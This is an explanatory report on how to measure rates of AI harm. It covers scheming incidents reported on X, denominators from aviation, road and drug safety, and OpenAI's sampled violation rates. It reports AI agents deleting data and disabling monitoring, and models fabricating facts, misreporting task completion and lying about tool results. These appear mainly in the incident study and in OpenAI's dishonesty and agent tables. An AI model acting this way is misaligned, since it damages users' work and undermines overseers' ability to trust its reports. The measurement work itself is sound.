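The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has tried to find incidents without relying on news reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the centre looked for "scheming", which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its user or developer did not intend. Users often post evidence of such behaviour online, as screenshots or links to their conversations.

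The team searched X for posts that mentioned AI together with either scheming or a shocked reaction, and that included an image or a shared chat. The search found about 3.4 million posts between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the strength of the evidence in each from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. It gave 895 posts at least 5. The team then merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

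The paper defines "incident" differently from the OECD. It counts any case in which an agent acts against its user's wishes or conceals something, even if nobody is harmed. Some cases did involve harm, such as when a coding agent deleted a company's entire online infrastructure, including two and a half years of student work. But the paper describes most of the harm as limited or easy to reverse, and acknowledges that simple incompetence could explain some of the worst cases.

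Monthly incidents rose almost fivefold. To see whether people were just posting more, the team compared this with two broader series.

| | 12 October – 12 November 2025 | 9 February – 12 March 2026 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 |
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 |

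The three rows grew at different rates, so the rise is unlikely to come only from more people complaining about AI. That should have increased all three at about the same pace.

Neither comparison series accounts for growth in the use of agents, because both count posts, and people can change how they use AI without changing how often they post. Someone who used to ask a chatbot questions and now leaves an agent to work on their files overnight gives the AI far more opportunities to delete something, but may complain about AI no more often than before. OpenClaw and several new models built for this kind of work came out during the study.

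If the 1.7-fold growth in screened posts fully captured people's greater willingness to post, dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves about 2.9-fold growth from changes in the amount of agent use and the rate of misbehaviour combined. If agent use also tripled in those four months, agents did not become more likely to misbehave on a given task. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the number they need, which is how many times a model could have schemed but didn't.

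Better evidence could also raise the incident count. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counts. If users started attaching fuller screenshots, many posts that would have scored 4 would score 5 and be counted, even if the agents behaved as before.

Errors by the grading model cast less doubt on the trend. The team tested the model on 52 posts, where it agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the two experts agreed with each other. A test this small would probably miss an error that affected one irrelevant post in a thousand. Across 183,420 posts, that error would create about 180 false reports, a fifth of the 895. But these false reports would have grown only about 1.7-fold, as the number of screened posts did, so they would have made the rise look smaller than it was.

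Merging reports of the same incident is also difficult. Software combined five posts about the coding service Replit into one incident, and the reviewers then split them into five. According to the paper, two of the posts report the same deleted database, two report the same wiped codebase, and one is a general round-up, so the count should probably have been two. Mistakes like this barely affect a total of 698, but they show why a long-running story is hard to count.

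The study therefore gives strong evidence that this behaviour happens outside laboratories and that people documented much more of it in March than in October, but only weak evidence that agents became worse.

### The later monthly figures

The Centre now publishes regular figures through its Loss of Control Observatory. Recorded incidents nearly doubled from 158 in June 2026 to 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), and The News International called this a record high.

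Recorded incidents rose from 5.3 a day in June to 9.9 in July, but the last month of the original study had already averaged 10.0 a day (319 incidents in 32 days). If the Observatory has kept the same method, incidents fell by almost half between early March and June, then returned to about their earlier rate in July. A report on July can therefore show a near doubling or almost no change, depending on whether it starts from June or March. The rate may still have reached a record, since DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), an AI-generated news brief, gives 11.3 a day for the 30 days to 7 August and calls this the highest yet. If people gave agents more work in July than in March, as seems likely, recorded incidents per task fell over those months.

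Eastern Eye adds that software developers posted most of the cases recorded this year. They use agents heavily and can recognise when one has gone wrong. The count would probably miss a similar rise among office workers or patients, and it could fall just because developers grew bored of posting about failures they had come to expect.

### What drug regulators learn without a denominator

Medicine has long relied on voluntary reports. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, for example, lets patients report suspected side effects of their medicines. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite it as a precedent because regulators find the reports useful even though they can't confirm each one. Regulators can discover an unknown side effect from a few detailed reports, or open an investigation after a sudden cluster, without knowing how many people took the drug.

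Drug-safety analysts can also compare reports with each other. A common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, is the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular side effect, divided by the same share for all other drugs.

The method would carry over to AI. Suppose a database holds 200 reports about chatbot A, 30 of which concern self-harm, and 1,000 reports about all other chatbots, 50 of which concern self-harm. The shares are 15% and 5%, so the ratio is 3. Chatbot A may have far more users or attract far more press than its rivals, but this doesn't affect the ratio as long as it multiplies every kind of report by the same factor, because that factor cancels out when the shares are calculated.

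The comparison between scheming incidents and other posts on X similarly removes the effect of anything that influences both kinds of post equally, such as growth in the number of people on X who discuss AI, but not the effect of something that influences only one, such as growth in the use of agents.

The ratio can also change because of publicity or because of what else people report. A well-publicised lawsuit about self-harm would bring in mostly reports of that harm, raising chatbot A's ratio even if its behaviour hadn't changed. If chatbot A's developer fixed its billing errors and complaints about them stopped, self-harm would make up a larger share of the remaining reports, and the product would look more dangerous even though it had improved. A chatbot with three times its rivals' rate of every kind of incident would still have a ratio of exactly 1.

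For these reasons, drug regulators treat a high ratio as grounds to investigate, not as an estimate of risk. To find out whether chatbot A's users are harmed more often, an investigator would need to know how much people use it.

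## Choosing what to divide by

An investigator could measure the use of chatbot A by counting its users, their messages or the hours they spend on it, and each choice would give a different rate of harm. Aviation and road safety have used the same few denominators for decades, and understanding why those work helps in choosing one for AI.

### Flights and miles

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 36 accidents in 2025, when commercial jets made 33.1 million departures and flew for 78.3 million hours. That comes to 1.09 accidents per million departures, or 0.46 per million flight hours. Departures are usually the better denominator because most of the danger is near the ground. From 2016 to 2025, 35% of fatal accidents happened during landing, which takes up about 1% of a 90-minute flight. Cruising takes up 57% of the flight but accounted for 10%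 of fatal accidents.

A ten-hour flight lasts as long as five two-hour flights but has one landing instead of five. If airlines replaced short flights with long ones, accidents per flight hour would fall even if landings were no safer. Flight hours are a suitable denominator for dangers that increase with time in the air, such as the hail that damaged an airliner over Poland in July 2025. Counts of flights and flight hours are both reliable because airlines log every flight, including those on which nothing goes wrong.

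Even so, reputable sources can report different accident rates. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, gives 1.32 accidents per million flights for 2025, about a fifth more than Boeing's data imply. Boeing leaves out smaller aircraft, jets built in China or the former Soviet Union, and non-fatal injuries from turbulence, so the two rates probably cover different flights as well as different accidents.

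Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, compare US road deaths in 1976 and 2024. Deaths fell by 12%, from 44,525 to 39,345, but deaths per 100 million miles fell by 64%, from 3.35 to 1.20, because Americans were driving about two and a half times as far. Miles are a good denominator for cars because a crash can happen anywhere along a journey and vehicles already measure distance. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, found nearly 20 studies that set benchmarks for automated cars, and all of them used miles.

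Some miles are more dangerous than others, though. Scanlon and colleagues describe an automated fleet in San Francisco that began testing in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After its commercial launch, it moved to busier areas, where the benchmark crash rate was over 30% above that average. If the fleet had matched the benchmark rate in every area, its crashes per mile would have risen by more than 30%.

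Santoro considers self-driving cars the only area of AI that mostly escapes the lack of a denominator. The claim holds for the unit, distance driven, but less well for the data. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, makes companies report crashes but not how far their vehicles drive, and it warns that its crash counts are therefore "not normalized". IIHS, a safety institute funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to require mileage. NHTSA declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), explaining that the programme exists to give early warning of defects and that investigators can ask for mileage later.

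A national rate for automated cars therefore depends on the data companies volunteer. Waymo (2026) covered 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026 and reported 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag than human drivers had in the same areas. By September, Waymo had reported on 270 million miles. When Scanlon and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no other company that had let researchers download both its crash data and its mileage.

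### The candidates for AI

No single unit suits AI products as well as the mile suits cars. The main candidates are:

| Denominator | What it captures | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | How many people a product could affect | The provider; surveys give estimates | Someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who chats all day |
| Accounts | How many logins exist | The provider | One person can have several, and a family or office can share one |
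| Conversations | Separate exchanges with the AI | The provider | One may contain two messages and another 2,000 |
| Messages | Chances to give a bad reply | The provider | A recipe request counts the same as a cry for help |
| Tokens | The amount of text a model processes | The provider or cloud company | The total rises when a model "thinks" for longer before it answers |
| Completed tasks | Finished pieces of work | The provider or the business using the agent | Tasks that stopped because the agent broke something drop out |
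| Hours of agent work | Time that agents spend acting | The provider or the business using the agent | A faster agent fits more risky actions into each hour |
| Automated decisions | Judgements about people, such as loan refusals | The bank, employer or hospital | Trivial and life-changing decisions count equally |
| Occasions when the harm could occur | Only the use that carries the risk in question | Nobody, until someone searches the logs | The rate depends on where the searcher draws the line |

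The choice of usage measure can change the result a lot. In the index that Trout and colleagues built for insurers, incidents per unit of usage fell to about a fifth of their 2023 level by 2025. They combined five measures of usage and tested the effect of leaving one out. Without ChatGPT's weekly users, the ratio falls to 11% of its 2023 level, but without the monthly users of Gemini, Google's chatbot, it falls to 25%.

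Ratios based on single pairs of measures differ even more. Trout and colleagues compared entries about generative AI in the AI Incident Database with what businesses spend on access to AI models. Spending grew 25-fold in two years, so the ratio fell to 8.7% of its starting level. They also compared OpenAI's content-moderation figures with the number of ChatGPT messages. Between 2024 and 2025 the moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell only to 87.5%. The two comparisons count different incidents over different periods, so the denominator isn't the only reason for the gap. But someone who saw only the first comparison would conclude that AI had become far safer, even though the second suggests little change.

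Spending and tokens are especially poor denominators because they can change while people's use of AI stays the same. If a provider halves its prices, the same use costs half as much. Trout and colleagues point out that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can use orders of magnitude more tokens for a marginal gain. If a provider switched to a model that used ten times as many tokens to produce the same answers, incidents per token would fall by 90%.

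### OpenAI's figures for users and messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the prevalence of three kinds of distress, each as both a share of users and a share of messages.

| | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
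| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs) | 0.01% (possible signs) |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% (potentially heightened attachment) | 0.03% (potentially heightened attachment) |

The shares of users are higher because one worrying message is enough to include a user. For psychosis and mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages. If the same criteria apply to both, the average affected user sends one worrying message for every seven messages of any kind that an average user sends. So if people send 70 messages a week on average, an affected user sends about ten that show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate is rough because the 0.01% share of messages is rounded, and the true ratio could be from about 4 to 15.

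The same calculation doesn't work for suicide because the two figures use different criteria. The 0.15% of users includes only people who show explicit indicators of planning or intent, so someone who writes that their family would be better off without them might add to the 0.05% of messages but not to the 0.15% of users. The share of users who show any sign of suicidal thoughts is therefore probably higher than 0.15%. The three categories also overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the figures significantly.

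All of these numbers describe users' distress, not failures by ChatGPT. But emotional reliance is less clear-cut, because an engaging chatbot may help cause the attachment.

OpenAI reports failures separately. It estimates that after an update to GPT-5, the rate of replies in real use that fell short of its guidelines dropped by 65% for suicide and self-harm, 65% for other mental health issues, and about 80% for emotional reliance, but it doesn't give the rates before the update. The updated model also gave acceptable replies in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the other 9% isn't an estimate of the failure rate in everyday use.

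### Counting only the risky occasions

Most messages give a chatbot no chance to mishandle a suicidal user. Counting only those that do separates two questions that a rate per message combines:

failures per message = share of messages that are risky × failures per risky message

Suppose that after an update, failures per risky message fall by 65%, but risky messages triple as a share of the total because more people talk to the chatbot about their troubles. Failures per message then rise by 5%, since 0.35 × 3 = 1.05. The model has become much better at handling a crisis, but an average message is slightly more likely to end in failure. An engineer checking whether the update worked needs the rate per risky message.

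Mengesha and colleagues provide a template for specifying such a denominator. The analyst names a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, for example, the opportunity is a user seeking support, and the risk event is a harmful response. With this template, the analyst must state the denominator before looking for data to estimate it.

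The failure rate also depends on which conversations someone decides to count as risky. Suppose a provider finds 1,000 bad replies in 10,000 conversations about explicit suicidal plans, a failure rate of 10%. The next year it also counts 40,000 conversations with milder signs, 500 of which contain a bad reply. The rate falls to 1,500 in 50,000, or 3%, even though the chatbot handles both kinds of conversation as it did before.

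For deliberate attacks, the number of risky occasions is usually unknown. Mengesha and colleagues considered fraud with cloned voices, where the natural denominator is the number of people fraudsters try to deceive. Fraudsters don't disclose that number, and few people report a failed attempt. The fallback is the number of people who could be targets, but that population hardly changes from year to year, so the rate rises and falls almost exactly as the incident count does.

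A denominator for deepfakes is just as hard to find. Santoro suggests dividing by the number of synthetic files, the number of people who see them or the number of settings in which they could do damage. No registry records any of these. Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### Decisions in hospitals and hiring

Santoro proposes three denominators for AI in healthcare. The narrowest is the model output, such as a risk score, whether or not anyone looks at it. The second is the AI-assisted decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The broadest is the patient encounter in which any AI system is active. In a hypothetical example, a hospital records 20 harmed patients in each of two years. In the second year it installs software that doubles the number of risk scores, but no clinician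 opens the new ones, so the rate per score halves while the number of harmed patients stays the same.

| Denominator | Total, year 1 | Harms per 10,000 | Total, year 2 | Harms per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 2,000,000 | 0.1 | 4,000,000 | 0.05 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 40,000 | 5 | 40,000 | 5 |
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 20 | 10,000 | 20 |

The rate per output has halved, though patients are no safer. The decision looks like the best of the three denominators, since that is where AI affects care. Most electronic health records don't yet flag these decisions, but Santoro thinks better logging could fix that. Encounters are the easiest to estimate, but counting them gives the same weight to an AI system that booked the appointment as to one that suggested the diagnosis.

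Counting AI-assisted decisions leaves out missed warnings. If software that should warn of sepsis gives no warning, there is no recommendation and so no decision to count, even though the patient may die. For missed warnings, a better denominator is the number of patients who had the condition. Even an accurate rate wouldn't show that AI caused the harm. Researchers would have to compare these patients with similar patients treated without AI, as Santoro notes.

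A denominator can also be too coarse when errors are common. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) quotes Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, whose team tested AI scribes, which write up doctors' notes, and found multiple errors in each patient encounter. The share of encounters with an error would then be 100%, and it would stay at 100% even if a better scribe cut the errors in each encounter from six to two. Errors per encounter is more useful because it would show the improvement.

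Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. The number of large companies using it therefore has little room to grow, but the number of applicants that AI rejects could still multiply. Neither employers nor the firms that sell the software have to publish that number.

### Steps and tasks

An AI agent works in steps, such as opening a file, running a command or sending an email. If each step has the same probability *p* of causing a failure, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a task of *n* steps is:

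1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With one failure in 10,000 steps, the chance rises almost in proportion to the length of the task at first:

| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 5 (a short chat) | 0.05% |
| 40 | 0.4% |
| 300 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 26% |

Suppose people give an agent 100,000 tasks in each of two periods. In the first period, every task takes five steps, and about 50 tasks fail. In the second, half of the tasks take 300 steps, and about 1,500 fail. The failure rate per step is one in 10,000 in both periods, but the rate per task rises thirtyfold, from 0.05% to 1.5%.

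Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task an agent can complete without help doubles roughly every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. If the tasks people assign grew that fast, the failure rate per step would have to fall to about an eighth of its previous level each year to keep the failure rate per task from rising. People may not assign longer tasks as soon as agents can do them, so the required reduction is probably smaller.

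Someone who leaves an agent to reorganise a company's files wants to know how likely the whole job is to go wrong, so failures per task are more useful to them than failures per step. They should count tasks started rather than tasks completed, because an agent that deletes the files halfway through never completes the job. The rate per step can also hide an improvement. If a new version needs 100 steps for work that used to take 300, the chance of failure per task falls from 3% to 1% with no change in the rate per step.

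If one step in 10,000 fails on average, at most 3% of 300-step tasks can fail, even without assuming that failures are independent, because there are only enough failures to affect 3% of the tasks. If failures cluster, fewer tasks fail. For example, if every failed task contained ten failures, the share would be 0.3%.

Assuming that every step is equally risky is more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues note that chatbots can get worse over long conversations, and the same may be true of agents on long tasks. If each of the first 200 steps of a 300-step task had a one in 10,000 chance of failure, and each of the last 100 had a one in 1,000 chance, about 11% of tasks would fail. But a provider that measured its rate per step on short tasks would predict 3%.

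### What usage data is public

The best-known usage figure is ChatGPT's number of weekly users. Mengesha and colleagues put it at 300 million in January 2025, halfway through a two-year period in which it rose about sixfold. For other measures, Trout and colleagues drew on the research group Epoch AI, which compiles figures for Gemini's monthly users, daily ChatGPT messages and the tokens that providers process. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates business spending.

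These series are hard to combine. Someone who opens Gemini once a month counts as a monthly user but appears in only one week's total, so adding Gemini's monthly users to ChatGPT's weekly users would give Gemini too much weight. Trout and colleagues found no figure for ChatGPT messages in 2023. They consider Google's token counts particularly inflated because Google runs AI on its search queries, including those of people who never chose to use a chatbot.

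Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of Americans who use any chatbot by multiplying ChatGPT's weekly users by the share who live in the United States, roughly 18%, and dividing by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. For January 2024, that is 140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75, or about 34 million. The result for December 2025 is about 243 million, but it depends more heavily on the traffic data, because ChatGPT's share had fallen to around 60%. Web traffic also leaves out people who use a phone app.

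Providers say much less about what people use AI for. As of May 2026, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who discuss suicide, so Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% to every chatbot. That figure may be a poor guide to Character AI, whose chatbots play characters and tend to agree with their users. Character AI had about 45 million monthly users in 2025 and is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the best-known suicide cases.

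Surveys can help fill this gap because they ask people directly about their use. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults under 50 said they used AI for mental health support at least weekly. That is more than 200 times OpenAI's 0.15%. The two figures cover different populations, but much of the difference must come from the survey's question, since "support" can include advice about a stressful week at work. Dividing suicides by the survey figure would give a reassuringly low rate that applied mostly to people who were never at risk.

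Open-weight models are the largest gap in usage data. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computers, and its developer gets no record of how much they use it. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one copy may sit unused while another serves a million customers. Incidents caused by these models can still enter a database, so a rate that divides all recorded incidents by the use of ChatGPT and Gemini is too high. That rate would also rise if people moved from those services to open-weight models, even if no model became more dangerous.

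### Tests for a good denominator

Insurers face a similar choice when they decide what a premium should depend on. Scanlon and colleagues cite actuarial guidelines under which the measure should be directly proportional to expected losses and easy to obtain and verify. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001) gives the example of insurance for injured workers, where benefits depend on wages. Payroll is a better basis for the premium than the number of employees because it rises with wages.

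One test for proportionality is whether the expected harm would double if the denominator doubled and everything else about the use stayed the same. Flights of the same kind pass this test, and steps in an agent's work roughly do, but tokens don't, since a model can double those by thinking for longer.

A good denominator should also be hard to inflate. A hospital can easily generate risk scores that nobody reads, and a provider can make its agent split one action into two, but inventing patients is much harder. An auditor should be able to check the total against records that the company keeps for another purpose, such as bills.

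Every event in the numerator has to come from the use counted in the denominator. Dividing by completed tasks breaks this rule when the worst failures stop a task early, because the interrupted tasks aren't counted. The same problem arises with AI-assisted decisions when the failure is a missed warning, since a decision made without the warning may not be counted as AI-assisted.

Finally, the denominator should stay the same long enough to show a trend. The Casualty Actuarial Society warns that changing it can make the earlier history unusable. But AI products change so quickly that a provider may have to change it anyway. Counting messages made sense when people mainly chatted, but it is a poor measure of how much an agent is used when it works all night on one instruction. A provider that moves from messages to tasks can keep the old series useful by publishing both rates for a year, so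 that readers can see how much of any jump comes from the new unit.

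## How a provider measures its own rate

A provider that has chosen a denominator still needs the numerator, which is the number of incidents, and nobody can read every reply that a popular chatbot writes. Counting user complaints isn't enough, because people who ask for forbidden material rarely complain when they get it. The practical solution is to check a random sample of replies and estimate the total from it. Social media companies used this method on posts and videos before ChatGPT existed.

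### Why YouTube and Meta sample views

Companies' older public measure was the number of items they had taken down. YouTube removed nearly 9.6 million videos in the first three months of 2021, according to Barnett's *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021), a review that Google commissioned and paid for. Like a count of incidents, this number rises when detection improves as well as when violations increase, and it leaves out violating videos that YouTube didn't catch.

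Facebook used to draw attention to its "proactive rate", the share of removed hate speech that its software found before any user reported it. By 2021 this was over 97%, but Facebook (2021) conceded that the number "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Suppose a site hosts 1,000 hateful posts and removes 100 of them, 97 found by its software and three reported by users. Its proactive rate is 97%, even though 900 hateful posts are still up.

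A random sample of views includes violating posts that nobody detected or reported, in proportion to how often people saw them. Facebook (2019) made this the main argument for the measure, since such posts can matter more than those the company removes slowly. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls the result prevalence, the estimated percentage of all views that were of violating content. YouTube's "violative view rate" applies the same idea to videos.

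Both companies count views because a video that nobody watches does little damage. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* compares a video that stays up for more than a day but gets 100 views with one that reaches thousands of people in the few hours before its removal. The second video looks like the smaller failure if judged by speed of removal. Meta's *Prevalence* states the underlying assumption that harm is proportional to views. This assumption is crude, especially for YouTube's single rate, which gives a view of an insulting video the same weight as a view of one that endangers a child.

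In the last quarter of 2020, 0.16% to 0.18% of YouTube views were of videos that broke its rules, down by more than 70% from the same quarter of 2017. (Barnett's conclusion gives a rate of about 0.01%, but the review's table gives 0.18% for early 2021, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points.) The rate also depends on what the rules cover. Google's *Transparency Report* excludes spam and warns that the rate will rise whenever YouTube bans a new type of content.

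For a chatbot, the natural equivalent of a view is a reply. Most replies have one reader, so a sample of replies is also a sample of what people saw. This doesn't hold when a chatbot publishes its output, as Grok did on X, where thousands of people could see one image.

### From categories to a sample

In July 2026, OpenAI published rates it had measured this way. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests forecasts made by replaying old conversations with a new model. Checking the forecasts required measuring how often the released models actually misbehaved.

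OpenAI began by defining categories, including 20 for GPT-5.4. Eleven cover content that its rules forbid, such as hate and unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine mostly cover dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. All 20 describe what the model wrote or did, whether or not anyone was harmed, so the results are rates of policy violations and similar misbehaviour, not of AI incidents.

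The definitions are narrower than the labels suggest. The self-harm category covers only unsafe assistance, so a good reply to a suicidal user doesn't count. OpenAI's October 2025 figures, by contrast, counted the users in distress. "Fabricated facts" covers only statements that the model presents as true after indicating in its private reasoning that they aren't. Honest mistakes don't count, so the rate is a very poor measure of how often ChatGPT is wrong.

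Next, the team drew a random sample of about 1.3 million conversations from production traffic between August 2025 and March 2026. Around 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. An AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking, judged the last assistant turn in each conversation against written instructions for each category, which the team had fixed in advance. For the dishonesty categories, the grader also read the model's private reasoning.

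Finally, the provider divides the number of flagged replies by the number sampled. The grader flagged 3.7 GPT-5.4 replies per 100,000 for self-harm, or about 26 in a sample of 700,000.

### The rates OpenAI published

These are the production rates for the nine categories that Williams and colleagues report for all four models, in flagged replies per 100,000 assistant turns:

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
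|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
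| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Each of these violations occurs in a small share of replies. The most common, sexual content, appeared in about one in 900 GPT-5.4 replies. At that rate, a billion replies would contain about 1.1 million of these violations.

Six of the nine rates were higher for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5, and three were lower. The rates add up to 195 per 100,000 for GPT-5 and 274 for GPT-5.4, a rise of about 40%. These sums are upper limits on the share of replies with any of these violations, since one reply can count as both hate and harassment. They also give an explicit story the same weight as help with a violent crime, and the total rose even though the rates for helping with crimes fell by more than half.

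The rows are not a reliable ranking of the models. Williams and colleagues found that rates often changed more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Some rows also rest on very few cases. The fall in the self-harm rate starts from about 11 flagged GPT-5 replies, few enough for chance to matter. The GPT-5 rate of 0.1 for extremism is odd, because a single case among 200,000 conversations would give a rate of 0.5.

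The dishonesty categories have higher rates. This selection compares GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, again per 100,000 assistant turns:

| Category | What the model does | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | States as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | Claims to have done the task when it hasn't | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | Misstates or invents results from its tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
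| Calculator hacking | Uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Confirmation hacking | Asks needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 17.6 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled in one step, a larger change than most in the first table. The team first recorded the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts as 74 because of a transcription error. If nobody had noticed the error, that rate would have seemed to quadruple under GPT-5.4, when it actually rose by a fifth.

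A grader that works from a fixed list of misbehaviours written before GPT-5.1 would never have flagged calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model. Williams and colleagues therefore also run an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour, which found none in the GPT-5.4 sample. They calculate that the search would have caught any new kind that appeared in at least 3 replies per 100,000, but this assumes that it never misses a behaviour with ten or more examples in the sample. They tested the search on only one real case, calculator hacking, and did so in retrospect.

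### What the sample leaves out

The team sampled only part of OpenAI's traffic. The sample excludes:

- users who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models;
- Temporary Chats, which users can choose for conversations they don't want to keep;
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, and OpenAI's own employees;
- the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models;
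- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent;
- conversations with file attachments;
- models other than the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

Williams and colleagues accept that their rates best represent this filtered set of conversations. The exclusions probably bias the rates in different directions. Someone who wants a chatbot to write something forbidden has a reason to use a Temporary Chat or to opt out, so those missing conversations may be worse than average. Enterprise users mostly use the chatbot for work, so their conversations may be better than average.

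Switching between eligible and excluded chats is a bigger problem for trends. Suppose a million eligible replies include 100 violations, a rate of 10 per 100,000. Then a small group of users, responsible for 2% of the replies and 40 of the violations, switches to Temporary Chats, which are excluded. The remaining 980,000 replies include 60 violations, so the measured rate falls to 6.1 per 100,000 even though neither the model nor what people ask of it has changed.

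The exclusion of Codex matters more each month, as people hand more of their work to agents. OpenAI has published some figures for agents, but only for its own staff. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety testing, covers 54,218 internal coding tasks that OpenAI replayed in simulation with two models. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 tasks with GPT-6 Astra (63 per 100,000) and 73 with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (135 per 100,000). These rates aren't comparable with the chat rates, because the last turn of a coding task can involve a long series of actions. OpenAI also warns against treating them as a direct measure of what happens to its customers.

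### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader can miss a violation or flag an acceptable reply. Its sensitivity is the share of violations that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable replies that it flags. Together they determine the flagged rate:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides leaves the true rate multiplied by (sensitivity − false-positive rate). Dividing by that bracket gives the correction:

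true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The formula comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, who work at the image-sharing site Pinterest, include it as an optional step in their measurement system for the site (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, 2026).

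False positives matter so much because acceptable replies far outnumber violations. Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000 and a grader has 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The first column below shows the result. In the second, the provider halves the grader's false positives. In the third, it keeps the original grader, but violations double.

| Per 100,000 replies | Original | Better grader | Twice the violations |
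|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Violations flagged | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Acceptable replies flagged | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Total flagged | 109 | 59 | 118 |

Switching to the better grader cuts the flagged rate by almost half, even though the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed. Doubling the number of violations raises the flagged rate by only 8%. Keeping the same grader therefore prevents false alarms about a trend, but a real trend may still go unnoticed.

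The correction gives the right answer in every column if the provider knows the grader's error rates. For rare violations, it must know them very precisely. If the provider in the first column believed that its false-positive rate was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, it would calculate a true rate of 21 per 100,000, twice the real figure. If it believed 0.11%, it would get a negative number. To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check nearly 400,000 acceptable replies.

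It is much cheaper to check only the replies that the grader flagged:

true rate = flagged rate × share of flags that are correct ÷ sensitivity

In the first column, reviewers would read the 109 flagged replies, confirm nine violations and divide by the grader's sensitivity of 0.9 to get 10. This requires knowing the sensitivity, which is hard to measure because the one missed violation is somewhere among the 99,891 replies that the grader passed. A provider can test the grader on known violations, but these may be easier to spot than the ones nobody has found.

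OpenAI's graders must have a far lower false-positive rate than the one in this example. The self-harm grader flagged only 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so its false-positive rate would be about 0.004% even if every flag were wrong. Small errors still matter in the rarest categories. A false-positive rate of 0.002% would produce two false flags per 100,000 replies, which is more than half of the self-harm rate but under 2% of the rate for sexual content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that its labels may be imprecise for uncommon behaviours.

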